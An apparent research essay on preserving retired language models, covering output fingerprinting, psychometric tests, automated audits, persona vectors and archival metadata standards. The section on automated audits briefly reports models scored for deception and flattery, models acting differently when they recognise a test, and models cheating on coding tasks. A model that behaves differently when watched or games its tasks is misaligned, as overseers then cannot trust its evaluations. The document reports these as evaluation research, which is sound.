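Averages over several contexts can also hide differences. Suppose the original model jokes in 2 per cent of coding sessions and 38 per cent of casual chats, while an imitation jokes in 20 per cent of both. If the archive holds as many coding sessions as casual chats, both models have an overall rate of 20 per cent. Gao and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing replies only with others to the same prompt.

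### Identifying a model from its answers

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written a given reply. After training on 10,000 replies from each model, it identified the source of new replies correctly 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

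The researchers altered the replies to see what the classifier relied on. When trained and tested on replies with the words in random order, it was still right 88.9 per cent of the time, so word choice carries much of the signal. It was right 91.8 per cent of the time on replies that another model had translated into Chinese, so some differences survive a complete change of wording. With summaries of the replies, the figure fell to 58.1 per cent. An archive that keeps only summaries of conversations to protect privacy would lose much of what makes a model recognisable.

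Much shorter answers can be enough to identify a model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) asked 94 models for one word at a time with prompts such as "Name a smell". When most models answer "lavender", one that repeatedly answers "petrichor" is easy to recognise. Forty answers identified the exact model 92.5 per cent of the time. *One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 models for lists of 294 numbers between 1 and 355, chosen on instinct. A single list identified the model 92.7 per cent of the time, and four lists raised this to 97.1 per cent.

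These habits also seem fairly stable. When Parikh questioned 14 of the models again, several weeks to three months later, their favourite answers matched the earlier ones on 89 per cent of questions.

| Work | Design | Result | Main weakness for an archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 25 prompts, 10 replies each from two models | 77.4% median power, with a 5% false-alarm rate | A changed system prompt can set it off |
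| Wang and colleagues | 20 tool choices, 50 samples each | 630 of 630 pairs separated, no false alarms in 36 | Covers only the choice of tools |
| Sun and colleagues | 10,000 training replies per model, then one reply at a time | 97.1% correct among 5 models | Only 59.8% correct among four sizes of one model |
| Parikh | 40 one-word answers | 92.5% correct among 94 models | A system prompt costs 6 to 16 points |
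| Meng and colleagues | One list of 294 numbers | 92.7% correct among 51 models | No obvious link between the numbers and character |

Identifying a model correctly shows only that it is closer to its namesake than to the other candidates, so it may still not be a faithful copy. Parikh tested 96 services that claimed to run particular open-weight models and found that 92 were closest to the model they claimed. One of the other four was sold as Llama 4 Maverick but was running Google's Gemma 4. A stricter test showed that 18 of the 92 still differed from other services running the same model.

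Such tests give an archive a cheap way to catch gross errors, such as a mislabelled file or a request that went to a newer model. Parikh's whole audit took 36,918 requests and cost $7.20. An archivist could ask the same questions at the start and end of every sampling session and store the answers with the transcripts.

But a restored model could pass them all after losing its sense of humour. Two models can also give similar answers without having a common origin. Parikh found that Writer's Palmyra X5 and a version of Qwen3 were each other's closest match, but points out that this doesn't prove one came from the other. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that identifying a model from its outputs is less reliable than examining its weights.

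### Predicting replies that the archive doesn't contain

In a prediction test, an archivist could collect 50 replies to each of several hundred held-out prompts while the model is running, and calculate how often the model refuses each one. Years later, a researcher would read the main collection and predict the refusal rate for every held-out prompt.

Suppose the original refused four prompts 0, 10, 50 and 100 per cent of the time, and the researcher predicts 5, 20, 40 and 90 per cent. The average squared error, with rates written as proportions, is about 0.008. Somebody who knew only the overall rate would predict 40 per cent for every prompt and have an error of 0.155, so the transcripts seem to have helped a lot.

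The transcripts may have helped less than it appears, because the researcher could have guessed that any model would refuse the fourth prompt. A second researcher should read another model's transcripts and then predict this model's responses to the same prompts. If both researchers do equally well, the first has learned about language models in general from the collection and little about this one.

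Nobody seems to have tested an archive like this, but Sun and colleagues' work suggests that a researcher could use one to predict some of a model's style on new prompts. They trained classifiers to identify which of four smaller models had written a reply, then tested them on replies to a different set of prompts. Accuracy stayed above 88 per cent for every combination of prompt sets, even when the training prompts were synthetic and the test prompts came from real users. Refusals and values may be harder to predict, since they depend more on what somebody has asked.

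### Can questionnaires measure character?

All these comparisons need something to measure, and psychologists' questionnaires are the most obvious choice. They are short, cheap and already tested on people, but the results for language models are mostly discouraging.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight open-weight models long and short versions of a values questionnaire and a personality questionnaire. They then measured how likely each model was to give certain replies to 104 real requests for help or advice. Earlier work with 681 human raters had linked those replies to the same values and traits.

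The long and short questionnaires agreed quite well, with an average correlation between their rankings of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. But the correlation between a questionnaire and the model's likely replies was only about 0.3 for values and between 0.11 and 0.26 for personality. It was negative for some models. The same replies did relate to people's questionnaire answers, so the two kinds of measure aren't simply about different things.

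Song and colleagues think the wording of the questions is part of the reason. A question about whether someone likes helping others is obviously about kindness, so a model can give the answer people approve of. When the researchers rewrote the questions to make the purpose less obvious, the models answered less consistently. Their own measure also has limits. It scores replies that somebody else wrote instead of what the model would freely say, and it needs token probabilities, which are often unavailable for closed models.

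*The Personality Illusion* (2025) similarly found that models gave stable descriptions of their personalities, but that these descriptions didn't consistently predict what the models did in tasks.

*MindShift* (2025) gave models a clinical personality inventory after adding prompts meant to raise or lower their scores. When the prompts were strongly worded, large models' scores moved in the expected direction at least 95 per cent of the time. The paper concludes that the inventory is valid. This result shows that the inventory can detect a personality that a prompt has just described to the model, but not that the scores would predict how the model treats a user without such a prompt, which is what an archive needs.

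Wording can also change the scores. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites differences of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy from trivial changes such as adding spaces or reordering examples. Newer models may be steadier. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compared two prompts with the same meaning and found fairly small changes for GPT-5.4 and its mini version, but larger ones for other models, sometimes in only one language. The researchers collected the two sets of answers at different times, so updates to the models could explain some of the change.

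Most such tests also start from an empty conversation. *CAPE* (2025) criticises this and proposes adding conversation history before each question. This method would suit an archive better, since long conversations can change how a model behaves.

If an archive uses a questionnaire at all, it should treat the answers as a sample of how the model describes itself, as it would treat answers in an interview.

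### Automated audits

Another approach is to put the model in a realistic situation and score what it does. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates this. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, called a seed instruction. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception or flattery.

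Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions, and *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181. In the later version, two auditors ran each scenario once, producing 362 transcripts per model, and three judges from different companies scored each transcript. This makes the results less dependent on any one auditor or judge. But one run per auditor is too few to measure how much a model's behaviour varies within a single scenario.

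Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Doubling the number of scenarios that tempt a model to flatter would raise its flattery score without any change in the model. An archivist would also need to write new scenarios, since Petri's mostly test for misbehaviour and wouldn't reveal much about a model's sense of humour.

Petri covers many behaviours, while Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, examines one in depth. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations* reports that researchers can now use the two together, and that Anthropic has handed Petri's development to a non-profit, Meridian Labs. An archive could use Petri to survey a model's behaviour and Bloom to examine whatever seemed distinctive.

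A model that recognises it is being audited may behave differently. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, the two changes led to a median drop of 47 per cent in how often Claude models said they were being tested. The remaining rate is about half the original, and it doesn't count cases where a model noticed the test without saying so.

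The changes also affected the scores. Several models acted on their own initiative less often, apparently because the temptations were now harder to notice. A later researcher who compared scores from the two versions could mistake a change in the tool for a change in the models.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily Petri's coding audits could pass for real use. The audits' realism score rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent when the researchers gave the auditor system prompts, tool descriptions and code from real deployments. The rate at which models cheated on the tasks didn't change significantly, so unrealistic tests don't distort every result. Later researchers could use the same kinds of materials to build more convincing tests of a model's restored weights, which gives archivists another reason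 to save them with the model.

The models used as auditors and judges are soon retired too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two auditors in Petri 2.0, has already been retired, so outsiders can no longer repeat that audit exactly. But if an archive keeps the transcripts, a newer judge can score the old and new transcripts together.

### Measures that need the weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can also measure its internal activity. A persona vector is a direction in this activity that goes with a particular trait. To find one for flattery, researchers record the activity while the model writes flattering replies and again while it writes frank ones. They average each set and subtract:

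v = average activity (flattering) − average activity (frank)

Researchers can then measure how far the model's activity in a new conversation lies along v. This may show a drift towards flattery before it is obvious in the text. The measurement still depends on the examples somebody chose, and a vector that works in short chats may work less well in long ones.

If the developer records a model's internal activity on a few hundred fixed texts before retirement, whoever restores the model can run the same texts through the stored weights and compare the numbers, which should match apart from rounding. Only the developer can do this for a closed model. The comparison would catch a damaged file or wrong setting without random sampling, although the filters and other software around the model would need separate tests.

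Researchers can't transfer the vectors to an imitation with a different architecture, because its internal activity has a different structure. They could look for a flattery direction in the imitation too, but finding one wouldn't show that it worked the same way as the original's.

### The dispute over metrics

Anima Labs objects to reducing a model's behaviour to a list of scores too early. It argues that models are so complex that nobody can know in advance which aspects will matter, and that a short list can mislead people about what it leaves out. Developers may also start training models to score well, which makes the scores less informative. The group recommends long conversations led by a varied set of experts, and comparing how different continuations of the same conversation develop.

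This argument is particularly strong for an archive, whose users will ask questions that nobody has thought of yet. If an archivist in 2026 had kept only scores for warmth, humour and refusals, a historian in 2046 couldn't study how the model handled being wrong.

To test faithfulness, researchers have to decide what to compare. If they choose the measures after seeing the replies, they can pick ones that support the conclusion they already favour. In the ranking experiments described earlier, the researchers had to report a failure because they had fixed their threshold beforehand. Using more measures doesn't solve the problem, because with 100 measures and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each, a perfect restoration would fail about five.

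Anima Labs accepts that people sometimes need a simple signal of better or worse, and asks only that they reduce the evidence to one as late as possible. An archive can do this by keeping full transcripts permanently and choosing a few fixed measures for each test, so that other tests can apply different measures to the same transcripts.

Expert judgement can also be scored. Suppose someone who knew the original well reads 20 pairs of long conversations, each with one from the original and one from the restored model, and tries to pick the original. If the expert is right 15 times, luck is an unlikely explanation, because guessing would do that well only about 2 per cent of the time. The expert can consider anything, including qualities that nobody has named, and can then explain how the restored model differed. Such experts will be hard to find after 20 years, so an archive that wants their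 help should ask them early to write down what they look for.

### Can another model learn the character?

If the weights are lost or inaccessible, researchers might train another model on the transcripts. Anima Labs lists among its areas of work training on preserved collections to study continuity after a model is withdrawn. Published experiments suggest that style carries over quite easily.

Sun and colleagues trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on replies from a Llama model and another on replies from a Gemma model. A classifier could then tell the two copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time. They also trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues. This reduced the classifier's accuracy from 96.5 per cent to 59.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50, so the shared training had removed most, but not all, of the difference in style.

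These results show that the students picked up something distinctive from their training texts, but not how close either student came to its teacher, because Sun and colleagues didn't use the classifier to distinguish students from their teachers. An archive would need to make that comparison, using held-out prompts.

Other habits may depend more on the base model that training starts from. Wang and colleagues studied Hermes, a family of chat models whose makers applied the same training recipe to three base models. In its choice of tools, each Hermes model stayed closer to its own base than to the other two. By contrast, models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 resembled each other whatever their base. The kind or amount of training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show which.

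Instructions alone did worse. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o mini that it was GPT-4o, then described GPT-4o's tool choices to it, then added examples. Their test detected the substitution every time, and the description and examples made the match slightly worse. Users who try to move a companion to a new model with a written description may get the tone right but find that the new model makes different choices. The experiment didn't measure tone, which may be what many of them care about most.

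*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of services that misrepresent which model they sell, cites older research in which copies trained on a system's outputs were hard to tell apart from the original in casual use. A good imitation could therefore be useful in a museum, where visitors want a sense of what an old model was like to talk to.

Held-out tests measure an imitation's faithfulness only in the kinds of conversation they cover. An imitation could pass every test on homework, coding and medical questions and still respond differently from the original in a 200-turn conversation about grief. If the transcripts contain nothing similar, the imitation has to rely on its earlier training, so its reply may reflect the character of the model that the researchers started with.

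An imitation can also give the same replies as the original model through different mechanisms. When Claude wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit", it chose that word before writing the line, but an imitation could learn to write the same couplet without planning the rhyme. Researchers who studied the imitation's internal activity would need the original's weights to find out whether the two worked alike.

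Tessera and Janus saw an advantage in old models not knowing the ideas that came after them. An imitation built on a newer model also loses this advantage. Researchers in 2040 could train a recent model to write like Claude Opus 3 and to say that it hasn't heard of later ideas, but its answers may still draw on them.

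## What must a record contain before later research can rely on it?

Anyone who compares a restored model with its old replies needs to know which snapshot produced them, what input it had received, and how many other replies were discarded. The other information they need depends on what they want to find out.

| Research purpose | Minimum record | What transcripts alone cannot support |
|---|---|---|
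| History of a product | Dated random samples of ordinary use, the system prompts and filters in force at each date, and the share of each kind of use | How common a behaviour was, or whether a change came from the model or from the software around it |
| Comparison of character across models | The same prompts and settings for every model, several replies to each prompt, and the scoring rules | Whether a difference comes from the models or from their users |
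| Replication of a published result | The snapshot in a form that runs, plus the original prompts, settings, outputs and scoring code | A fresh run. Researchers can only score the old replies again |
| Study of internal mechanisms | Weights, architecture code and tokenizer, and for some questions the training data | Any direct observation of the model's internal activity |
| Investigation of an incident | The complete log in order, with tool calls and their results, permissions, filters and staff actions | What the model actually did through its tools, or how likely it was to do it again |

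Some questions about behaviour also need more than text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher testing whether a model's text fits the physical world would check whether the model gives "leaves", which is unusual but possible, a higher probability than "water", which is impossible. A transcript shows only the word the model produced, which was probably neither, but a researcher with the weights can calculate both probabilities.

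### The record, field by field

No agreed standard exists, so the specification below is a proposal. It applies to each reply or conversation in an archive, though many entries, such as a system prompt, need to be stored only once.

| Field | What to write down | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact snapshot | The dated identifier in the response, as well as the name in the request | Crediting one version with another's reply |
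| Date | The time of each request, with the type of account and the region | Missing a gradual or unannounced update |
| Full context | System prompt, earlier turns, documents, stored notes, and the description and results of every tool | Mistaking obedience to an instruction for a habit |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limit and seed, or "hidden by the provider" | Mistaking the effect of a setting for the model's own variety |
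| Complete outputs | Every reply, including refusals, error messages, empty replies and ones that hit the length limit | Making the model look abler or more willing than it was |
| Number of attempts | How many requests somebody made, and why they stopped | Taking a fluke for a habit |
| Selection rule | Who chose the item, from what pool and by what rule | Treating favourites as a sample |
| Exclusions | What somebody left out, how much of it and why | Generalising to cases the collection doesn't cover |
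| Redactions | Where somebody removed or replaced text, what kind of text, and whether they did it before or after the model replied | Judging a reply against a message the model never received |
| Annotators | Who or what added each label, their instructions, and where they disagreed | Treating an opinion as an observation |
| Checksums | A code for each file, the method and date, and where a separate copy of the code is | Failing to notice that a file has changed |

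If an archivist can't fill in a field, "unknown" is a better entry than a blank. A blank under "tools" could mean that the model had no tools or that nobody checked.

A record needs the account type and region as well as the date because, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, OpenAI has sometimes released changes to ChatGPT to some users before others, or without announcing them. Two people using the same model name on the same afternoon could therefore reach different systems.

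The reason for stopping matters more than it might seem. Suppose a model makes a joke about death in 10 per cent of its replies to a certain prompt. One researcher collects 40 replies and counts the jokes. Another keeps going until the first joke appears, on attempt N, and reports a rate of 1/N. If p is the true rate, the second researcher will on average report

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

which comes to about 26 per cent when p is 10 per cent. The overestimate arises because a joke on the first attempt counts as a rate of 100 per cent. Later readers can allow for this only if they know why the researcher stopped.

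The speech-recognition report *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (Gatere, 2026) is a useful example of how to disclose exclusions. Its system for Kalenjin, a Kenyan language, had a word error rate of 68.74 per cent on 2,411 test items. Gatere explains that these exclude items with annotation markers, digits or very short transcriptions, and warns that the score isn't an independent estimate because the data used to choose among versions of the system also contained some test items. A reader who saw only the percentage could not discover either problem.

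The main precaution with labels is to keep them separate from the original record. *The Living Library* (2026) describes how the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library uses a language model to transcribe letters and describe photographs in a collection of roughly 300,000 records. The original metadata never changes, and the library stores the model's additions separately so that archivists can review and edit them. An archive of transcripts could do the same with labels such as "refusal" or "warm". If a judge model mislabelled polite refusals, researchers could then discard its labels without changing the replies.

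### One transcript, with and without its record

Suppose someone in 2046 finds a short text in a file named after a long-retired model. In it, a user writes that her sister hasn't spoken to her since their father's funeral, and asks whether to send a letter. The model replies, "Yes. Keep it short, and don't explain yourself."

A historian who read only the example reply in the file might conclude that the model was blunt and quick to give advice. Suppose the file also came with a full record. A researcher sent the same message 41 times on 4 May 2026 to one dated snapshot, at a temperature of 1 and with no tools. The system prompt told the model to answer in no more than two sentences, which may explain why the reply seemed blunt. One request timed out. In the 40 replies that came back, the model recommended a letter 31 times, asked what had happened six times, and suggested a counsellor three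 times. The researcher saved all 40 and used the first as the example. Two people labelled the replies and disagreed about two. The user was fictional, so nothing needed redacting.

| Inference | From the bare transcript | From the transcript and its record |
|---|---|---|
| The model could give this reply | Only if the reader trusts the file name | Yes, on that date and in that context |
| It usually recommended a letter | No | Yes, in 31 of 40 replies, so the true rate was probably between 62 and 88 per cent |
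| It was terse by habit | No | No, because the system prompt required short answers |
| It sometimes suggested a counsellor | No | Yes, in three of 40 replies |
| Nobody has altered the text | No | Yes, since the date of the checksum, if its separate copy is secure |
| It gave similar advice in other family quarrels | No | No, because the researcher tried only one |

With the record, the historian can be more confident about the advice but no longer has evidence of bluntness. The record also shows how the researcher could address the remaining doubt while the model is still running: repeat the request without the two-sentence limit, and then with a dozen different quarrels. Outsiders in 2046 will not be able to run either test.

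### What the archival standards supply

Archivists designing such a record can start from the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), one of the most widely applied standards in digital preservation. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), a group of space agencies, prepared it, and the International Organization for Standardization published the third edition as *Space Data System Practices* (2025).

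OAIS separates a digital object from the information people need to make sense of it. For a model's weights, that includes the architecture code and tokenizer. For a transcript, it could be as simple as a note that "T" means temperature. CCSDS's *Information Preparation to Enable Long-Term Use* (2024), a companion document, lists five further kinds of information that an archive should keep with an object:

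- Reference information identifies it, as a snapshot's dated name does.
- Provenance information covers where it came from, who has held it and what they did to it.
- Context information is the background a reader needs, such as related publications and funders. It doesn't mean the text a model receives before it answers, so an archive of language models should use a different word for one of them.
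- Fixity information lets people check that nobody has changed it.
- Access rights information covers ownership, licences, privacy and embargoes.

The companion document also warns about facts that "everyone knows" and so nobody writes down. In its example, a programmer's comment that software "will run on Cray-like machines" may mean that it needs a computer that uses double-precision numbers by default. Similarly, staff at an AI company might all know that a public model name pointed to a different snapshot during launch week. CCSDS advises projects to record such knowledge in as much detail as possible while they are running, because the participants may be the only people who have it.

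The third edition of OAIS adds the preservation objective, a specific aim that someone can achieve using the preserved information. This makes it easier to test whether users can understand an object without help from its makers. An archive of a model could set the objective of estimating how often the model refused medical questions, to within 5 percentage points. It could then give the record to someone who had never used the model and check whether their estimate was that accurate.

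But OAIS is a conceptual framework. ISO states that it "does not specify a design or an implementation", so an archive could conform to it and still not record how many attempts it took to produce a transcript.

PREMIS, a data dictionary maintained by the Library of Congress, is closer to a form that someone could fill in. Its *Hierarchical Listing of Semantic Units* lists fields for objects, events, agents and rights. An archivist could enter a sampling run as an event, the transcripts as its objects, and the researcher and the model as agents with different roles. Every event must have a type and a date, but significant properties, fixity and the version of an agent are optional.

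PREMIS has no dedicated field for a system prompt, a temperature or a number of attempts. Archives can record these in its general containers for details and extensions, but two archives might put the temperature in different places, which would make it hard for software to compare their collections. The Society of American Archivists' *Preservation Metadata Implementation Strategies (PREMIS)* explains that the standard is designed to leave technical details of particular formats to other standards. Somebody would have to write such a standard for language-model transcripts.

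PREMIS treats objects as immutable, so changing one creates a new, related object. This rule suits redaction well because a transcript with the names removed would have its own entry and checksum, linked to the sealed original.

If an archive enters its checksums in the fixity fields of PREMIS, it also has to name the method used to calculate them. CCSDS also suggests recording where the checksums are kept, who can change them, and the results of every check. Someone who can edit both a transcript and its checksum can hide an alteration, so the two should be stored separately. A checksum can only reveal changes made after it was calculated, so a transcript forged before then can still pass every check.

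### Model cards and the records of open models

A model card is a document that typically describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limitations. It can help a later reader identify the model and understand what its developer meant it to do. But the developer usually writes it, and because it describes the model in general, it can't show where a particular reply came from.

It is easiest to see how well such documents work in practice with open models, because their records are public. In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) examined 191,375 model repositories on Hugging Face and 2,214 papers about small or adapted language models. They asked whether a librarian could use the public evidence to identify each model, connect it to its paper, trace it to the model it came from, and find its files.

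At least one useful clue existed for 90.7 per cent of the papers, but only 18.1 per cent had both usable evidence of the model's origins and some released code or instructions. Only 6.1 per cent also had a direct link and more substantial files, such as weights or data. The biggest practical gap was the lack of such files, which were missing for 265 of the 401 papers that had usable evidence of origins and some released code or instructions.

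Links were often ambiguous too. About 10.5 per cent of the papers linked to Hugging Face, but Lu and colleagues could match only 5.6 per cent to a specific repository. A link might lead to the paper's own model, the model it was built on, or one used for comparison.

These figures come from targeted searches for small and adapted models, so they don't describe Hugging Face as a whole. They measure the available evidence, not whether anyone could run the models. Still, they suggest that publishing a model doesn't by itself produce a usable record, even when its makers have no reason to withhold information.

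Lu and colleagues propose a minimum of seven fields: the model's role (such as base or fine-tuned), the form of its files, its relation to the paper, its relation to earlier models, the strength of the evidence for its origins, what its makers released, and the licence. These would make a good catalogue entry for a set of weights, but they don't cover prompts, settings or replies, so a record of character would also need the fields proposed above.

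### What libraries and archives have done so far

Libraries and archives have published far more on using AI than on preserving it. *AI in Archival Science* (2024), a systematic review, found 32 papers on using AI to improve access to records and three on using it for preservation. Those three are about preserving digitised photographs and other records, not AI systems.

People in the field have noticed the gap. The last of the four points in the Digital Preservation Coalition's *dp and artificial intelligence a 4 point plan* is the possibility of preserving AI itself, which the author admits "may be a flight of fancy" given its size and complexity. In *Algorithms, Archives, and the Layers We Usually Forget*, the blogger metaarchivist recalls that preserving algorithms has come up in discussions of standards for years, and argues after a 2025 conference that it should "come off the back burner".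 *Challenges in data preservation for AI and ML systems*, a peer-reviewed paper, reports a shortage of good practice for preserving the data.

*A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025), from a European project, calls existing work on AI preservation modest and proposes a reproducible pipeline for the AI models that heritage researchers use in their notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. The pipeline would cover training data and software dependencies as well as models. It should help people rerun a heritage study, but it isn't designed to capture how a commercial chatbot treated its users.

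Particle physicists have gone into more practical detail. They increasingly use trained models to analyse collisions, and other groups need to reuse those models years later. Araz, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Les Houches guide to reusable ML models in LHC analyses*, discuss how to publish models for reuse and keep their behaviour stable across computing environments and over long periods. In a talk at CERN, *Machine-learning preservation from ATLAS' view*, Procter (2025) raised the problems of changing software and of rerunning an analysis long after publication.

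A restored physics model is easier to check than a restored language model if it takes a description of a collision and returns a number. Its makers can store a few thousand inputs with the correct outputs, and anyone can test the restored copy against them. A record of a language model needs many replies to each input, and somebody has to decide which inputs matter.

### What closed models can and cannot show

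Michaelov and colleagues describe the limits of even a complete record of a closed model. Their argument is mainly conceptual and draws on earlier experiments. They define a closed model as the whole system behind an interface such as ChatGPT, and argue that researchers who use one face three problems.

The same model name can refer to different versions over time, so a result from one day may not apply on another. Once a version disappears, nobody can replicate research on it.

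Researchers face a credit assignment problem because a reply comes from the whole system, which may include a hidden system prompt, filters, web search and user memory, and they can't tell which part is responsible. Claude was one of the few closed models whose developer had published even part of the system prompt.

The last problem is information restriction. Outsiders see a model's text but not its internal activity, and they rarely get useful probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now old, that gave researchers the probabilities of words of their choice.

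They conclude that a closed model is good enough to show that some system can do a task, or to produce a solution that people can verify, such as a mathematical proof. In principle, it could also support evaluations and comparisons, but only if the provider fixed these problems. It can't support research on internal mechanisms at all.

The best-known dispute over model versioning began in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Performance at identifying prime numbers varied by up to 60 per cent between versions. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, but Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a change in behaviour isn't the same as a loss of ability.

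Suppose a model is asked whether each of 500 numbers is prime, and all of them are. A version that always answers "prime" scores 100 per cent, and an updated version that always answers "not prime" scores zero. The behaviour has reversed, but neither version can tell whether a number is prime. Anyone who has the numbers and the replies can quickly see this, while someone who has only the two scores would report a collapse in mathematical ability. Both of the GPT-3.5 versions in the real study are now unavailable, so outsiders who want to know what changed have to rely on the replies that somebody kept.

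Open weights solve the versioning problem if researchers keep the files, and they let people study a model apart from the product around it. But Michaelov and colleagues accept that open weights have limits. A developer can update or remove an open model, so researchers should record when and where they downloaded it and keep a copy if the licence allows. Differences in hardware and software can still affect results. Explaining why a model behaves as it does may require its training data, and without that data researchers can't be sure that it didn't include a test's questions. Open weights also don't fix a badly designed test.

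The argument applies less to a historical archive, because it concerns claims about how a model will behave in future. A historian who wants to know what ChatGPT did in spring 2026 can learn this from a large random sample from those months, even if OpenAI changed the system in June and nobody knows whether a filter or the model wrote a particular refusal. Michaelov and colleagues make a similar exception for research on how deployed systems affect people. Credit assignment remains a serious problem for anyone studying the model's own character, since a change in the system prompt could look like a change in temperament. The developer could largely solve this problem by depositing dated system prompts and filter rules.

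### Who can see the record, and who checks it

Some of this material can't be made public immediately. The "open" in OAIS refers to how people develop the standard, and ISO says it doesn't mean unrestricted access. An archive could publish its catalogue, prompts, counts and checksums right away, let approved researchers read donated conversations in a secure room, and seal the originals of redacted ones. The access rules should include a date for opening restricted material and a way to appeal if access is refused.

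Independent checks have to cover both the archive and its contents. Auditors can use the ISO standard *Audit and Certification of Trustworthy Digital Repositories* (2025) to assess whether an institution is likely to look after its holdings. But an institution could pass such an audit even if it had stored 10,000 transcripts with the wrong system prompt.

An outside auditor could check the contents by comparing 200 of those transcripts, chosen at random, with the raw responses and the developer's logs. If 1 per cent of all the transcripts were wrong, the auditor would have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^200). This check works only while the logs exist, and many companies delete them on a schedule.

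Developers could make forgery much harder by adding a digital signature to every API response. A signature is a code that only the developer can produce but anyone can check, so a historian could confirm that a reply came from a named snapshot. PREMIS already has fields for signatures. The developer would have to publish the means of checking them somewhere that would outlast the company.

Laws that require developers to document their models, such as the European Union's AI Act, might preserve some of the background, but documenting a model doesn't require keeping its weights, its old system prompts or a sample of its replies. Before relying on any such law, an archivist should check its text for who must keep the documents, how long they must keep them after the model is withdrawn, and whether anyone except a regulator can read them. Privacy law, by contrast, may require an archive to delete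 a conversation that it has no lasting permission to hold.

### What cannot wait until after retirement

Most of the fields take almost no effort to fill in when the record is made. A program that saves a model's reply can just as easily save the whole response, the request and the time. At two kilobytes of extra information per conversation, the notes for 10,000 conversations would take up 20 megabytes. Collecting repeated samples costs money, but not much. Twenty replies of 500 tokens to each of 1,000 prompts come to 10 million tokens, which would cost $150 at an assumed price of $15 per million.

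Once a closed model is retired, outsiders can't recover a missing snapshot name, count discarded replies, or find out whether the model gave a two-sentence answer out of habit or because it was instructed to. Even the developer can't reconstruct a filter or system prompt that it overwrote.

People can add labels, translate transcripts, write catalogue entries and convert files years later, when they may have better tools. They can also redact the public copies later if the originals are secure and the donors have agreed. An archivist with 60 days' notice should spend that time running the model and saving everything, including the failures, and leave most of the sorting for afterwards.

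During the same weeks, the developer's staff should list which snapshot each public name referred to, and on which dates. An engineer could probably do this in an afternoon.
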